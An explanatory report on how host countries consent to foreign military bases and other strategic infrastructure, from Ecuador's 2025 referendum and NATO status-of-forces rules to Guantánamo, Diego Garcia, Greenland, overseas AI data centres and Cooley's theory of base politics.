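# Host-Nation Consent to Foreign Strategic Infrastructure, from Military Bases to AI Compute

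## What is foreign strategic infrastructure, and who consents to it?

Foreign strategic infrastructure means facilities that one state, or its firms, own or run on another state's territory and that matter to somebody's security, such as air bases, listening posts, ports, power plants and, more recently, large data centres. These facilities normally need the host country's permission, which Ecuadorians have argued about for years. In 1999 the United States took a ten-year lease at the Manta air base for anti-drug work, with room for up to 475 US personnel, according to the EurAsian Times. Ecuador's constitution now prohibits foreign bases. President Daniel Noboa tried to remove the prohibition with the legislature's support, but voters rejected the change on 16 November 2025. Less than a year later, US forces were working at another Ecuadorian air base, Taura. The Straits Times' *Flight data,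 satellite images reveal growing US role at Ecuador air base* (2026) describes about 20 military flights, new construction and signs of a longer stay. Noboa replied that the United States has no base in the country and that its troops are there for temporary cooperation, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Daniel Noboa niega que EU tenga una base militar en Ecuador* (2026).

The host state is the state on whose territory a facility stands. The guest state, which treaties about troops call the sending state, is the one whose government or firms own or run the facility. "Strategic" is harder to define, but a workable test is whether losing the facility, or losing control of it, would hurt a state's defence, intelligence gathering or economy badly enough that its government would step in. Military bases and stations that intercept foreign communications meet this test by design. A port meets it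 if warships can use the same quays as container ships, or if most of the host's trade goes through the port. A power plant meets it if the national grid depends on the plant and a foreign firm controls the fuel or spare parts. Ports and power plants usually begin as business deals, so a host can end up with a strategic facility without ever having debated whether to accept one. The land normally remains the host's territory, whatever legal rights the host gives up over it.

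### Four parties, four answers

Ecuador's voters rejected a constitutional amendment to allow foreign military bases. The government had asked for the change because it wanted foreign help against drug cartels, according to Hairsine (2025) in *Ecuador voters reject referendum to bring back US bases*. In the legislature, 82 of 151 members voted for it, according to ConstitutionNet's *Ecuador's parliament approves proposed constitutional amendment on foreign military bases* (2025). So "the host's consent" can mean the consent of at least four parties: the government, the legislature, the national public and the community next to the site.

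Host governments consent by signing agreements. *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman, 2024), a study for the US Congress, explains that the United States often gets its basing rights through bilateral executive agreements. A US president can conclude one of these without the Senate vote that a treaty needs, and the host's own law determines whether its parliament votes. The public can mostly express its consent or opposition only through elections, opinion polls and protests. People who live nearby may have a say over land or building permits, or no formal say at all.

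A national referendum on bases is therefore unusually good evidence, and Ecuador's result was clear. The Consejo Nacional Electoral's *Resolución PLE-CNE-3-1-12-2025* (2025) gives the official result as 6,422,640 votes (60.82%) against lifting the ban and 4,136,617 (39.18%) in favour.

The No share on foreign bases was even higher in Manabí, the province where the American outpost at Manta once operated, at 70.61%. This is weak evidence that living near a foreign base makes people like the idea less, because voters in Manabí seem to have been rejecting Noboa's whole package. Ecuadorians answered four questions that day, and the Consejo Nacional Electoral's *Informe narrativo de rendicion de cuentas Manabi 2025* (2026) gives the provincial figures for all of them. Manabí's No share was about 10 points above the national share on bases, 11 on ending public funding for political parties, 13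 on shrinking the legislature and 10 on calling an assembly to write a new constitution. The gap on bases was narrowly the smallest of the four. A province with 1.3 million registered voters is also a poor proxy for the people who live beside a runway, and the runway now in dispute is in a different province, at Taura, near Guayaquil.

### Presence and use

Consent to presence is the host's permission for a facility to exist. Consent to use is its permission to run a particular operation from there. A host can give one without the other.

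*The Politics of Overseas Military Bases* (Yeo, 2017) describes how Turkey restricted American use of its bases in 2003. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq and wanted to open a northern front through Turkey, an ally that already hosted American forces. It offered a special aid package of $6 billion. Tens of thousands of Turks demonstrated against the war. The Americans had reason for weeks to expect approval, but the Turkish parliament rejected any use of Turkish air bases for attacks on Iraq. The vote applied only to that war and did not evict the American forces already in the country.

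Italy and Spain made a similar distinction in 2026, when they declined to give US planes access to bases for the war with Iran. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump then threatened to pull American troops out of both countries. His threat turned a dispute over use into one over presence. Consent to a foreign presence and consent to a particular use of it are separate in law and in logic, but each side can use one as a bargaining chip for the other.

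Noboa's defence of the Taura operation depends on a finer distinction, between a foreign base and foreign forces working at a national one. The wording of the referendum question makes this awkward for him. The prohibition that voters declined to lift covers foreign bases and foreign facilities with military purposes, and it also covers handing over national bases to foreign armed or security forces. It is therefore not enough for Noboa to show that Taura still belongs to Ecuador. He also has to show that Ecuador has not handed it over, and a former head of the Ecuadorian air force has warned that the arrangement may be illegal or unconstitutional. (On the other side, a vote to keep the ban is not a vote against every form of military cooperation, and nobody asked the voters about that.)

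### Whose facility is it?

The familiar case is a facility that belongs to an ally. Japan is the largest example, with 54,774 active-duty US service members permanently posted there in March 2024, according to Nicastro and Tilghman. Even an ally's facility can endanger its host. *Do the Benefits Outweigh the Risks of Hosting U.S. Military Bases?* (Teraoka, Klingner and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk after American B-1 bombers suddenly left RAF Fairford in Britain, reportedly because of an Iranian threat.

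A facility can also belong to the host's rival. This is rare, since few governments let an adversary build on their soil, and such facilities usually date from before the two countries became rivals. The United States, for example, established its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba after the Spanish-American War of 1898, more than half a century before the two governments became enemies.

In another case, the owner gets on well enough with the host but is a rival of the host's main ally. For example, a Chinese state firm might run a port terminal in a country that relies on the United States for its defence. This is the common modern case, mostly because both powers are active in so many countries. The United States has bases in at least 51 countries and defence ties with others, and China finances and builds ports and much else around the world. A government that deals with both may see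 nothing odd in taking protection from one and investment from the other, and the loudest objection often comes from the ally.

Djibouti, in the Horn of Africa, hosts both American and Chinese military bases. Nicastro and Tilghman mention discussion of a larger American presence in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, meant to forestall a Chinese base.

The term "rival-owned asset" covers facilities owned by a rival of the host or by a rival of the host's main ally. The politics differ because a host that fears the owner has its own reason to refuse, while a host whose ally fears the owner has to weigh the ally's fear against its own income.

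### How big the networks are

The United States has by far the largest network of military facilities abroad, but it is difficult to count them. Besides Nicastro and Tilghman's count, the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense) gives an official one in *FY 2025 Real Property Data Fast Facts* (2026), and the campaign group World BEYOND War gives another in *No Basis for These Bases* (2025).

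| Source | Date of figure | Unit | US total abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicastro and Tilghman | July 2024 | Bases | At least 128, in at least 51 countries |
| Department of War | 30 September 2025 | Property sites | 563 |
| World BEYOND War | July 2025 | Bases | 877, in 95 countries |

Nicastro and Tilghman divide their 128 sites into 68 "persistent" bases, which the United States has used continuously for at least 15 years and over which it has some operational control, and 60 other sites that fail one or both of those tests. They count only sites on foreign soil, which excludes bases on Guam, a US territory. Europe has 50 of the 128, the Indo-Pacific 44, the Middle East 19, Africa nine, and Latin America and the Caribbean six. Of the 68 persistent bases, 56 date from the Cold War.

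The Department of War counts pieces of property. Its list for 2023 has eight entries for Aviano Air Base in Italy, including housing complexes and a headquarters building, but none for Saudi Arabia, although thousands of American troops were there. American fighter squadrons keep deploying to Ämari Air Base in Estonia, and American money has funded construction there, yet Nicastro and Tilghman could find no US document that designates it as an overseas base. The Pentagon's master list of its lasting locations abroad is classified.

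Politics also affects the counting. World BEYOND War wants the bases closed, which gives it a reason to count inclusively. *Power, Projection, and Arrogance* (Abunahel, 2026), a later report from the same group, uses a figure of "over 800". Governments have a reason to count narrowly. Nicastro and Tilghman note that US officials may avoid the word "base" to escape scrutiny at home or to spare the host's feelings. In 1985 the US executive branch denied having or wanting bases in Honduras, although military construction had been under way there since at least August 1983. The US command responsible for South America insists that its "cooperative security locations", sites with few or no permanent American staff, are not bases, but the Pentagon's own definitions include them among its enduring overseas locations.

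For most purposes 128 is the best figure, because the criteria behind it are public. But it predates the war with Iran and may be out of date for the Gulf. A headcount avoids some of these problems. USAFacts' *Where are US troops stationed?* (2026) reports 221,599 US military and civilian personnel in foreign countries in December 2025.

The United States has far more foreign bases than any other country. World BEYOND War counts 370 belonging to eighteen other states, which makes the American total about 2.4 times theirs combined. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of the bases, puts the ratio at three or more, and the disagreement suggests how uncertain all these numbers are. Even on World BEYOND War's inclusive count, Russia and China each have fewer foreign bases than Türkiye, which ranks second and whose bases are nearly all close to home.

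China's publicly acknowledged base is in Djibouti. A second facility, at Ream in Cambodia, is now operational. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) identifies this as one of the main disclosures in the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's forces. The Pentagon expects more facilities. It judges that China's leaders would probably accept several levels of access, from garrisoned bases to facilities shared with the host, according to passages in The Week's *China wants PLA bases in Pakistan and Bangladesh* (2026). *New US Report Flags China's Willingness To Expand Military Bases In Bangladesh* (Singh, 2025) adds Sri Lanka and Myanmar to the places that China has "likely considered". These are American assessments of a rival's intentions, so they warrant some caution. But counting only bases would miss much of what worries American analysts.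 *Ports of Power* (Thome and Kennedy, 2026) treats China's overseas ports, bases and dual-use (civilian and military) facilities as parts of one maritime network.

Russia's network is also small and mostly close to home. SlashGear's *This Country Has The Most International Air Force Bases In 2026* (2026) places its foreign air bases in former Soviet states and a few active conflict zones.

### AI compute

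AI compute, the newest kind of strategic infrastructure, consists of the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house and power them. Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer queries. The biggest sites need gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inference benefits from being near its users, because distance adds delay, but training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. That is one reason why countries with spare energy can compete to host training, and why the United States announced plans in 2025 for large American-backed sites in the Gulf. Governments have begun to treat such sites as strategic because they concentrate so much value in one place.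 Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the dangers from the American perspective: a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights or sabotage the site, the host's law could compel a company to disclose data, the host could gain leverage over a guest that cannot leave cheaply, and an enemy could bomb the site. Data centres have already come under attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centre facilities in the Middle East.

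Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not that was true, the complaint was about the use of a building that was there as a commercial cloud facility. The distinction between presence and use therefore probably applies to data centres as well as bases, though the evidence for data centres is only inference and one attack, while the record for bases is long. A host could license a data centre and still object to military work inside it. Enforcing that objection would be harder than at an air base, because people outside the fence can see bombers take off but cannot tell what chips are computing. The host government may not be able to tell either unless the guest lets it look.

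## What legal rights does a host give up?

A host that keeps its territory still gives up some of its powers there, often under two agreements. A basing agreement gives the guest a place to operate from, and a status-of-forces agreement (SOFA) sets the legal position of the guest's troops, including which state may try them for crimes. NATO's members signed the best-known SOFA in London in June 1951, and the Government of Canada's *Status of Forces Agreement* (1951) has the full text. That treaty doesn't grant any bases, and its preamble leaves the decision to send forces, and most of the conditions, to separate agreements between the countries concerned.

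A site has extraterritorial status if some or all of the host's laws do not apply or are not enforced there. Most bases have this status to a small degree, and very few have it completely.

### Land, access, tax and exit

Hosts give up title to the land less often than any other right. Under Article IX of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, a visiting force is in effect a tenant. The host's authorities find the buildings and grounds the force needs, and host law governs how the force may use them unless a contract provides otherwise.

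The length of the tenancy varies enormously. The Philippines gave American forces access to some of its bases in 2014 for ten years, continuing after that until either side gives a year's notice. Britain and Mauritius agreed on 99 years for Diego Garcia. The lease of Guantánamo Bay has no end date at all. (A short term also gives the host regular chances to ask for more money.)

Whatever the length of an agreement, a host may also grant exclusive use of a site. Under a 2023 agreement, American personnel can work at three Danish air bases, Karup, Skrydstrup and Aalborg, in close coordination with the Danish armed forces, according to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *New agreement strengthens defense cooperation between Denmark and the United States*. These are Danish bases that Danish forces also use, whereas the Americans have exclusive use of the whole site at Guantánamo. A host that grants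 exclusive use gives up information as well as space, because a host that shares a runway knows roughly what takes off from it.

The NATO agreement is least detailed on the host's right to enter a base. A visiting unit may police the premises it occupies and take "all appropriate measures" to keep order and security there. Outside those premises, its military police need the host's agreement. The host's customs officers may search soldiers and their luggage but may not inspect official documents under seal. The agreement has no procedure for the host to inspect a base, so a host that wants one has to negotiate it. Germany did so in 1993, when it revised its supplementary agreement with the NATO countries that had forces there. German officials can now enter the bases after giving notice, or without notice in an emergency.

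The host gives up only part of its power to tax. It may not tax a soldier's military pay, and the force can import its equipment and reasonable quantities of supplies duty-free. But Article IX does not exempt soldiers from sales taxes on what they buy locally, and a soldier who also runs a business owes tax on the profits.

Any NATO member can leave the 1951 agreement on one year's notice. Doing so would end the agreed legal status of the foreign troops it hosts, which would cause difficulties for both sides, but it would not require the troops to leave. A government that wants to remove a base has to check the terms of the agreement that created it.

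### Who tries a soldier accused of a crime?

Article VII of the NATO Status of Forces Agreement starts by giving both states jurisdiction. The sending state's military authorities may try anyone subject to their military law. The host may try soldiers, the force's civilian staff and their families for offences committed on its territory.

The host and the sending state each have exclusive jurisdiction over acts that are crimes only under their own law. For example, only the sending state can try a soldier for breaking a military regulation that has no equivalent in host law.

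Most serious offences, such as theft, assault and killing, are crimes under both states' laws. Jurisdiction is then concurrent, and the agreement gives one state the primary right, meaning the right to prosecute first. The sending state has this right when the victim is the sending state itself or another member of its military community, or when the offence arose from "any act or omission done in the performance of official duty". The host has it in every other case.

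Finally, the state with the primary right can waive it. If the other state asks for a waiver and considers the case particularly important, the first must give the request "sympathetic consideration" but does not have to grant it.

Suppose an American airman stationed in Italy robs a shopkeeper while off duty. Robbery is a crime under both Italian and American military law, so the two countries have concurrent jurisdiction. Italy has the first right to prosecute because the victim is Italian and the airman was not working. The United States may ask Italy to waive that right, but Italy may refuse. If American military police already have the airman, they keep him until Italy charges him. If an Italian court acquits him, an American court-martial cannot try him again in Italy for the same offence, though his superiors can still discipline him for breaking military rules. If he had robbed another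 airman in the barracks, the United States would have had the first right to prosecute.

When foreign troops cause an accident on official duty, however, Article VII gives their own country the primary right to try them. In February 1998 an American Marine Corps jet on a training flight cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, in northern Italy, and killed 20 people. Italian prosecutors wanted to try the crew, but the crew had been on official duty, so the primary right belonged to the United States. In 1999 a court-martial in North Carolina acquitted the pilot of manslaughter. The acquittal caused outrage in Italy, but Italy had agreed decades earlier that a foreign military court would judge this kind of case, however many people died.

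When a force on duty damages a third party's property or injures someone, the host settles the claim under its own law. If a single sending state was responsible, that state reimburses 75% of the payment and the host bears the other 25%.

A lot therefore depends on who decides what counts as duty. For compensation claims, an arbitrator, who must be a current or former senior judge from the host country, makes the final decision. Article VII has no equivalent for criminal cases. Disputes go to negotiation, and in practice the accused's own commanders usually certify that he was on duty. This seems to me the largest concession in the agreement, and it is easy to miss because it is an omission.

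Side agreements can further reduce the host's jurisdiction. Germany has agreed to a general waiver of its primary right to exercise jurisdiction, though it can take back individual cases within 21 days where important interests of German justice require it. A reader of the 1951 text alone would overestimate how often German courts have priority.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Whose territory? | Who governs the site? | Term | How it ends |
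|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-owned base under the NATO SOFA | Host's | Host law applies; guest polices its own premises | Varies | SOFA: a year's notice. Base: under its own agreement |
| Guantánamo Bay (1903, 1934) | Cuba's | United States | None | Both governments agree, or the United States abandons it |
| Sovereign Base Areas, Cyprus (1960) | Britain's | Britain, with its own courts and police | None | Britain gives them up |
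| Diego Garcia (2025 treaty, not in force) | Mauritius's | Britain, using powers that Mauritius delegates | 99 years | Expiry, or earlier on very narrow grounds |
| Greenland (1951) | Denmark's | United States inside its defence areas, except over Danish nationals | Life of the North Atlantic Treaty | With that treaty |

The 1903 Guantánamo agreement separates sovereignty from power more completely than any of the others. The United States recognised Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty", and Cuba consented to American "complete jurisdiction and control" for as long as the United States occupies the leased area. The 1934 treaty keeps the lease in force until both countries agree to change it or the United States abandons the station, so Cuba cannot end it alone. Cuba's government has called the lease illegitimate for decades, on the grounds that the United States coerced Cuba into it. In 1901, while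 American troops still occupied the island, Cuba had to accept the Platt Amendment, which obliged it to provide land for naval stations. The occupation ended in 1902, and the lease followed in 1903. The United States can reply that Cuba confirmed the lease in 1934, long after the occupation ended.

The 1903 agreement between Cuba and the United States limits the use of Guantánamo Bay to coaling and naval stations "only, and for no other purpose". The United States has held terrorism suspects there since 2002, which is hard to reconcile with that limit, but the agreement names no court or arbitrator to whom Cuba could complain. The prisoners, however, can go to American courts. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that they could challenge their detention there because the United States had complete practical control of the base, even though Cuba was still formally sovereign.

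Cyprus is not, strictly speaking, a host, because the 1960 treaty that established the republic left two areas, Akrotiri and Dhekelia, under British sovereignty. They make up about 3% of the island. Britain runs them with a separate administration, police force and court. It also promised not to turn them into colonies, set up customs posts between them and the republic, or develop them for non-military purposes. This is the most complete loss of title in the table, but the rules about daily life are among the most accommodating to local people. Cypriots live and farm inside the areas and cross the boundary freely.

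#### Diego Garcia

The United States has a large base on Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean that Britain administers. Britain separated the island and the rest of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. The International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that the separation was unlawful. Under a treaty Britain and Mauritius signed on 22 May 2025, Mauritius would be sovereign over the whole archipelago but would authorise Britain to exercise Mauritius's sovereign powers on Diego Garcia so that the base could continue. Mauritius could end the arrangement early only if Britain failed to pay or if Mauritius came under attack, or threat of attack, from Britain or the base.

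None of this has taken effect. The British legislation failed to pass, and the United States withdrew its support amid a quarrel with Britain over Greenland and the use of the island against Iran. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, acknowledged on 23 September that the treaty could not go ahead without American backing. The reason is partly legal. The American base operates under a 1966 exchange of notes with Britain, which provides that the territory will remain under British sovereignty. Britain cannot change that agreement alone, so the United States has an effective veto over the 2025 treaty even though it did not sign it.

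In early November the two prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). On 17 November Ramgoolam told his parliament that Mauritius would not wait indefinitely and was considering all its options under international law, allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026) reports. Those options are limited. Santos's *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (2026) argues that the treaty is not legally dead, citing Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 18 bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, unless the signatory has made clear that it will not ratify, but it does not require anyone to ratify. Mauritius has a strong claim to sovereignty with or without the treaty, but Britain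 still runs the islands.

#### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark. Denmark's 1951 agreement with the United States allows the Americans to operate "defence areas" there that both governments consider necessary based on NATO's plans. Inside these areas the Americans can build, station troops and control landings, and they have exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel. That jurisdiction is considerably broader than what Article VII of the NATO SOFA grants. Denmark keeps sovereignty, and Danish officials keep the right to move freely everywhere in Greenland.

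The agreement allowed a large military presence. The United States had about 50 bases in Greenland at the height of the Cold War and has one today, the Pituffik Space Base, according to Fortune (2026). In 2004 the parties updated the agreement and added Greenland's government as a signatory. Since then the United States has had to "consult with and inform" the Danish and Greenlandic governments before making significant changes. By January 2026 American negotiators wanted to remove every limit on the US military presence, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026).

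President Trump and the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers signed an agreement on 22 September 2026 that expands US military access to Greenland. It amends the 1951 defense agreement without replacing it. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November, and the Danish parliament did so on 19 November by 109 votes to none, according to Xinhua's *Danish parliament approves deal expanding U.S. military access to Greenland* (2026). After that vote, the agreement needed only a diplomatic notification to Washington to take effect. Trump said it gives the United States "permanent control" over the island's security, while the Danish and Greenlandic governments said it cedes no sovereignty, as The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026) reports.

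The official text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, partly supports both descriptions. The preamble reaffirms Danish sovereignty and also refers to reinforcing the "permanent nature" of the defence arrangements. The United States may expand Pituffik and open a defence area at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, on terms still to be settled.

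The clause on further sites matters most, and it is ambiguous. The United States "may establish additional defense areas", after which the parties consult "to decide implementation details based on mutual agreement". If they have not agreed within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. On one reading, Denmark and Greenland have already agreed to new bases in principle and can negotiate only the details. On the other, those details include the site's location, size and activities, so refusing to agree on them amounts to a veto. The article provides for no step after the ministers, which favours the second reading. Still, a host that could once refuse any base outright must now object to the location or size of each one, against a much stronger ally.

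The 1951 agreement was to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty. The new one has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent, which makes it closer to the Guantánamo model than to an ordinary NATO base agreement. If Greenland becomes independent, Denmark and Greenland's government are to ensure that the new state stays in NATO and takes over Denmark's obligations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Folketing approves Greenland agreement with the US* (2026). Under the general law of treaties, a newly independent state can often decline to take on its predecessor's treaties, and this clause is meant to prevent Greenland from doing so.

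Greenland and Denmark also gave up some freedom to decide which other countries and investors to admit. States outside NATO may not set up military installations or keep a permanent military presence in Greenland unless the parties to the agreement consent. The agreement limits investors from certain countries in sensitive sectors, defined to include critical infrastructure and resource extraction. These terms, which are unusual in a basing agreement, give the United States a say over facilities it does not own and may never use. High North News reports that several political parties in Greenland's parliament supported the agreement but want tighter control over compliance.

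### Embassies are not foreign soil

Embassies, to which military bases are often compared, stand on the host's territory, though people often assume they are part of the foreign country. British law applies inside the French embassy in London, for example. But the embassy is inviolable. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), the host's officials may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission, and they may not search or seize the premises. The host must also protect the building from intruders. In return, Article 41 obliges diplomats to respect the host's laws.

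Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took refuge in Ecuador's embassy in London in 2012 to avoid extradition and stayed for almost seven years. British law applied to him the whole time, but British police could not enter the embassy without Ecuador's consent. In April 2019 the ambassador invited them in, and they arrested him. If the embassy had been Ecuadorian soil, Britain would have needed to extradite him from Ecuador.

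A country that hosts an embassy keeps all of its territory but gives up nearly all of its ability to enforce its law on the premises. Some governments have borrowed this idea to protect computer systems, in arrangements called "data embassies". An ordinary base and the people who work there usually have weaker protection than an embassy and its staff.

The gap matters most when a government gives diplomatic status to people at a military site. Anne Sacoolas's husband worked for the US government at RAF Croughton, an American communications station in England. In August 2019 she drove on the wrong side of the road and killed Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist. The NATO SOFA would have let Britain prosecute a family member, but a special arrangement gave families at Croughton diplomatic immunity, and she flew home. A British court did not sentence her until December 2022, when she appeared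 by video link.

### "Agreed locations" and "rotational presence"

When officials avoid calling a site a base, their choice of words can have legal effects, as it did in the Philippines. The country's 1987 constitution bans foreign military bases, troops and facilities unless a treaty approved by the senate allows them. The 2014 agreement with the United States was not such a treaty. It gave American forces rotational access to "agreed locations" and disclaimed any intention to set up a permanent base. Opponents sued, but in 2016 the Philippine Supreme Court upheld the agreement on the grounds that it merely carried out older treaties the senate had already approved, so the government avoided a new senate vote that it might have lost.

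The wording had some basis in fact, because the Philippines owns the land and any permanent buildings the Americans put up, and its officials have a right of access to the whole of each location. Cuban officials, by contrast, have had no access to Guantánamo for decades. However, American forces have operational control of the Philippine locations and can store equipment there, and if each unit leaves only when the next one arrives, Americans will be there all year round.

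Calling a deployment "rotational" can also help a government keep a promise to a third country. In the 1997 Founding Act, a political declaration, NATO told Russia that in the security conditions of the time it would avoid the "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". From 2017, NATO rotated battalions through Poland and the Baltic states, which allowed it to argue that it had stationed no forces there permanently.

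Calling a deployment a rotation rather than a posting makes much less difference to the soldiers' legal position. The NATO SOFA applies whether a force is "stationed there or passing in transit", so a soldier on a six-month rotation is treated the same under Article VII as one with a three-year posting. The Philippines has a similar rule for visiting American troops. In 2014 Joseph Scott Pemberton, a US Marine who was in the country only for an exercise, killed a Filipino woman, Jennifer Laude, while off duty. A Philippine court tried and convicted him, but he served his sentence in a Philippine military camp, guarded partly by Americans.

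## Why do governments agree to host, and why do they reopen the deal?

Governments accept these losses in return for protection, money, weapons, or help for the people in power. Most hosts get a mixture, and the mixture affects how long the deal lasts.

Protection matters most to a country with a dangerous neighbour. Foreign troops add to its defences and act as a "tripwire", because an attacker who killed some of them would probably draw their home country into the war. In *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?* (Blankenship, Preble et al., 2026), a collection of short roundtable essays, the political scientist Brian Blankenship notes that South Korea resisted American troop withdrawals through the 1970s and that Poland has pushed for a permanent US base. He expects relationships like these to last longer than those in which the host mainly wants compensation.

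Kawana (川名, 2012) explains in *海外基地の分析モデル* that the United States pays many of its hosts, but its officials dislike calling the money rent. They usually present it as military or economic aid unconnected with the base, which makes the true price hard to establish. Kawana puts the total at $200 million in 1974 and $2 billion in 1987. This aid often includes weapons, either as grants or through loans for buying American equipment. The United States also buys access by giving contracts to local firms, although the Cato Institute, an American think tank, warns that nobody knows whether such spending achieves its aims.

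Political support is even harder to put a value on. After Uzbekistan agreed to host a base in 2001, the United States went from imposing sanctions on it to giving it large-scale aid. Uzbekistan's president also gained the support of the US government, which had previously kept him at a distance.

### Hosts that charge and hosts that pay

Djibouti charges the United States rent for Camp Lemonnier, the main American base in Africa. In 2014 the United States agreed to pay about $63 million a year, up from about $38 million. South Korea instead contributes to the cost of the American forces on its soil. Under the two countries' 2024 Special Measures Agreement, it agreed to pay about 1.52 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) for 2026 towards construction, logistics and the wages of Korean staff. The United States still pays its own soldiers. Kawana lists Japan and Germany as other hosts that contribute.

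South Korea pays about seventeen times as much to host American troops as Djibouti receives for hosting them. The difference partly reflects the number of troops, but the direction of payment depends more on which side would lose more if they left. Djibouti could rent the land to somebody else, whereas South Korea would face North Korea with less help. A guest can exploit that dependence, as the Trump administration did in 2019 when it asked South Korea for about $5 billion a year, roughly five times the existing payment.

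### Cooley's theory

Some hosts leave a basing agreement alone for decades, and others end one within months. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Alexander Cooley's *Base Politics*, a 2005 article that he developed into a 2008 book of the same title. His full theory depends on two features of the host.

One factor is how much the regime depends on the security contract, meaning the base rights and everything the guest provides in exchange. A ruler depends on it heavily if he needs the aid to pay his security services or needs American recognition to look legitimate. The other factor is how credible the host's institutions make its contracts. A contract is more credible if an elected parliament has ratified it, independent courts can enforce it, and the parties likely to win the next election accept it.

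| | Institutions make contracts credible | Institutions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Regime depends heavily on the deal | Stable | Stable only while this regime lasts and still needs the deal |
| Regime depends little on the deal | Usually stable, despite complaints | Renegotiation or eviction likely |

In Cooley's theory, dictators are less dependable hosts than is commonly believed. They can ignore public opinion, but without a constitution, courts or a real legislature to restrain them, they can also ignore their treaties. If a dictator loses power, the agreement may end too. The United States lost Wheelus Air Base in Libya after Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969, and its listening posts in northern Iran after the Shah's regime collapsed in 1979.

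Democratising states are the most likely to reopen a deal. Cooley and Hopkin, in *Party Politics and Base Politics*, give three reasons. New parties compete for the same voters and have few loyal members, so they take hard positions to keep their activists. Nationalism wins votes, and a foreign base is an easy target, especially if the guest country supported the old dictator. And a new government can plausibly say that it is not bound by a contract a dictator signed in secret.

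These incentives are mostly reversed in a settled democracy. The main parties expect to govern, so they avoid promises about bases that they would later have to keep. They have probably also signed or ratified the current agreement, which makes it awkward for them to call it illegitimate. Cooley and Hopkin treat a democracy as settled rather than new once voters have returned a former opposition party to office for a second, non-consecutive term.

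### Spain from Franco to 1988

Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, had few allies when he signed the Pact of Madrid with the United States in 1953. The pact gave the Americans a naval station at Rota and air bases at Torrejón, Morón and Zaragoza. In return, Spain got an initial $226 million in military and economic aid, according to Cooley. Over the first ten years, the aid reached about $1.1 billion, plus $300 million in export credits, according to Cooley and Hopkin.

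The terms favoured the Americans. They had exclusive jurisdiction over their personnel in practice, and secret annexes, which Spain itself had asked to keep classified, dealt with nuclear questions and the troops' legal status. Spain never got a promise of defence from the United States under Franco, although the bases made its cities potential nuclear targets. (Torrejón is just outside Madrid.)

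Franco himself gained considerably from the agreements. Viñas (2003), in *La negociación y renegociación de los acuerdos hispano-norteamericanos, 1953-1988*, argues that they made the regime feel secure, strengthened the army against internal enemies and demoralised the opposition. They also opened the way to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, without which, Viñas believes, the regime could not have carried out the economic reforms of 1959 and enjoyed the boom that followed. In Cooley's terms, this was a regime with high dependence and weak institutions, and the deal lasted for the rest of Franco's life. The two governments renegotiated it several times but kept the exchange of bases for aid. Censorship helped keep the bases off the political agenda, even in 1966, when two American military planes collided over Palomares and the Americans had to recover four nuclear bombs.

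There was very little trouble over the bases soon after Franco died in November 1975, although the theory predicts it. Negotiators had almost finished a new agreement before he died, and the new government signed it in January 1976. After the 1977 election, the Socialists and Communists, who both opposed the bases, hardly mentioned them in parliament. Cooley and Hopkin explain this by the informal pact among party leaders to keep divisive questions from wrecking the transition. The Communists also wanted to look respectable. This account is reasonable, but it is not part of the general theory.

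The pact broke down around 1981. A weak centrist government took Spain into NATO and signed a new bases agreement in July 1982. The agreement applied NATO's rules on the status of forces and gave Spain more say over operations outside the NATO area. The Socialist leader, Felipe González, campaigned that year against NATO and promised a referendum on membership. He had recently moved his party towards the centre, and opposing NATO kept its unhappy activists on his side. Socialist mayors ran three of the four main base towns, where thousands of people marched against the bases.

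González won the election and soon found both positions inconvenient. His government kept the 1982 agreement but added a protocol separating it from NATO membership. In March 1986 he finally held the NATO referendum and asked Spaniards to stay in on three conditions: Spain would remain outside the integrated military command, it would keep its ban on nuclear weapons on its territory, and the American presence would shrink. Yes won by 52.5% to 39.9%.

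Spanish negotiators then used the result against the Americans. They said voters had made a significant reduction, including the closure of Torrejón, non-negotiable. They also stopped asking for aid, so the United States lost its usual means of persuasion. The 1988 agreement cut the American presence of about 12,000 troops by 40% and ended it at Torrejón and Zaragoza within three years.

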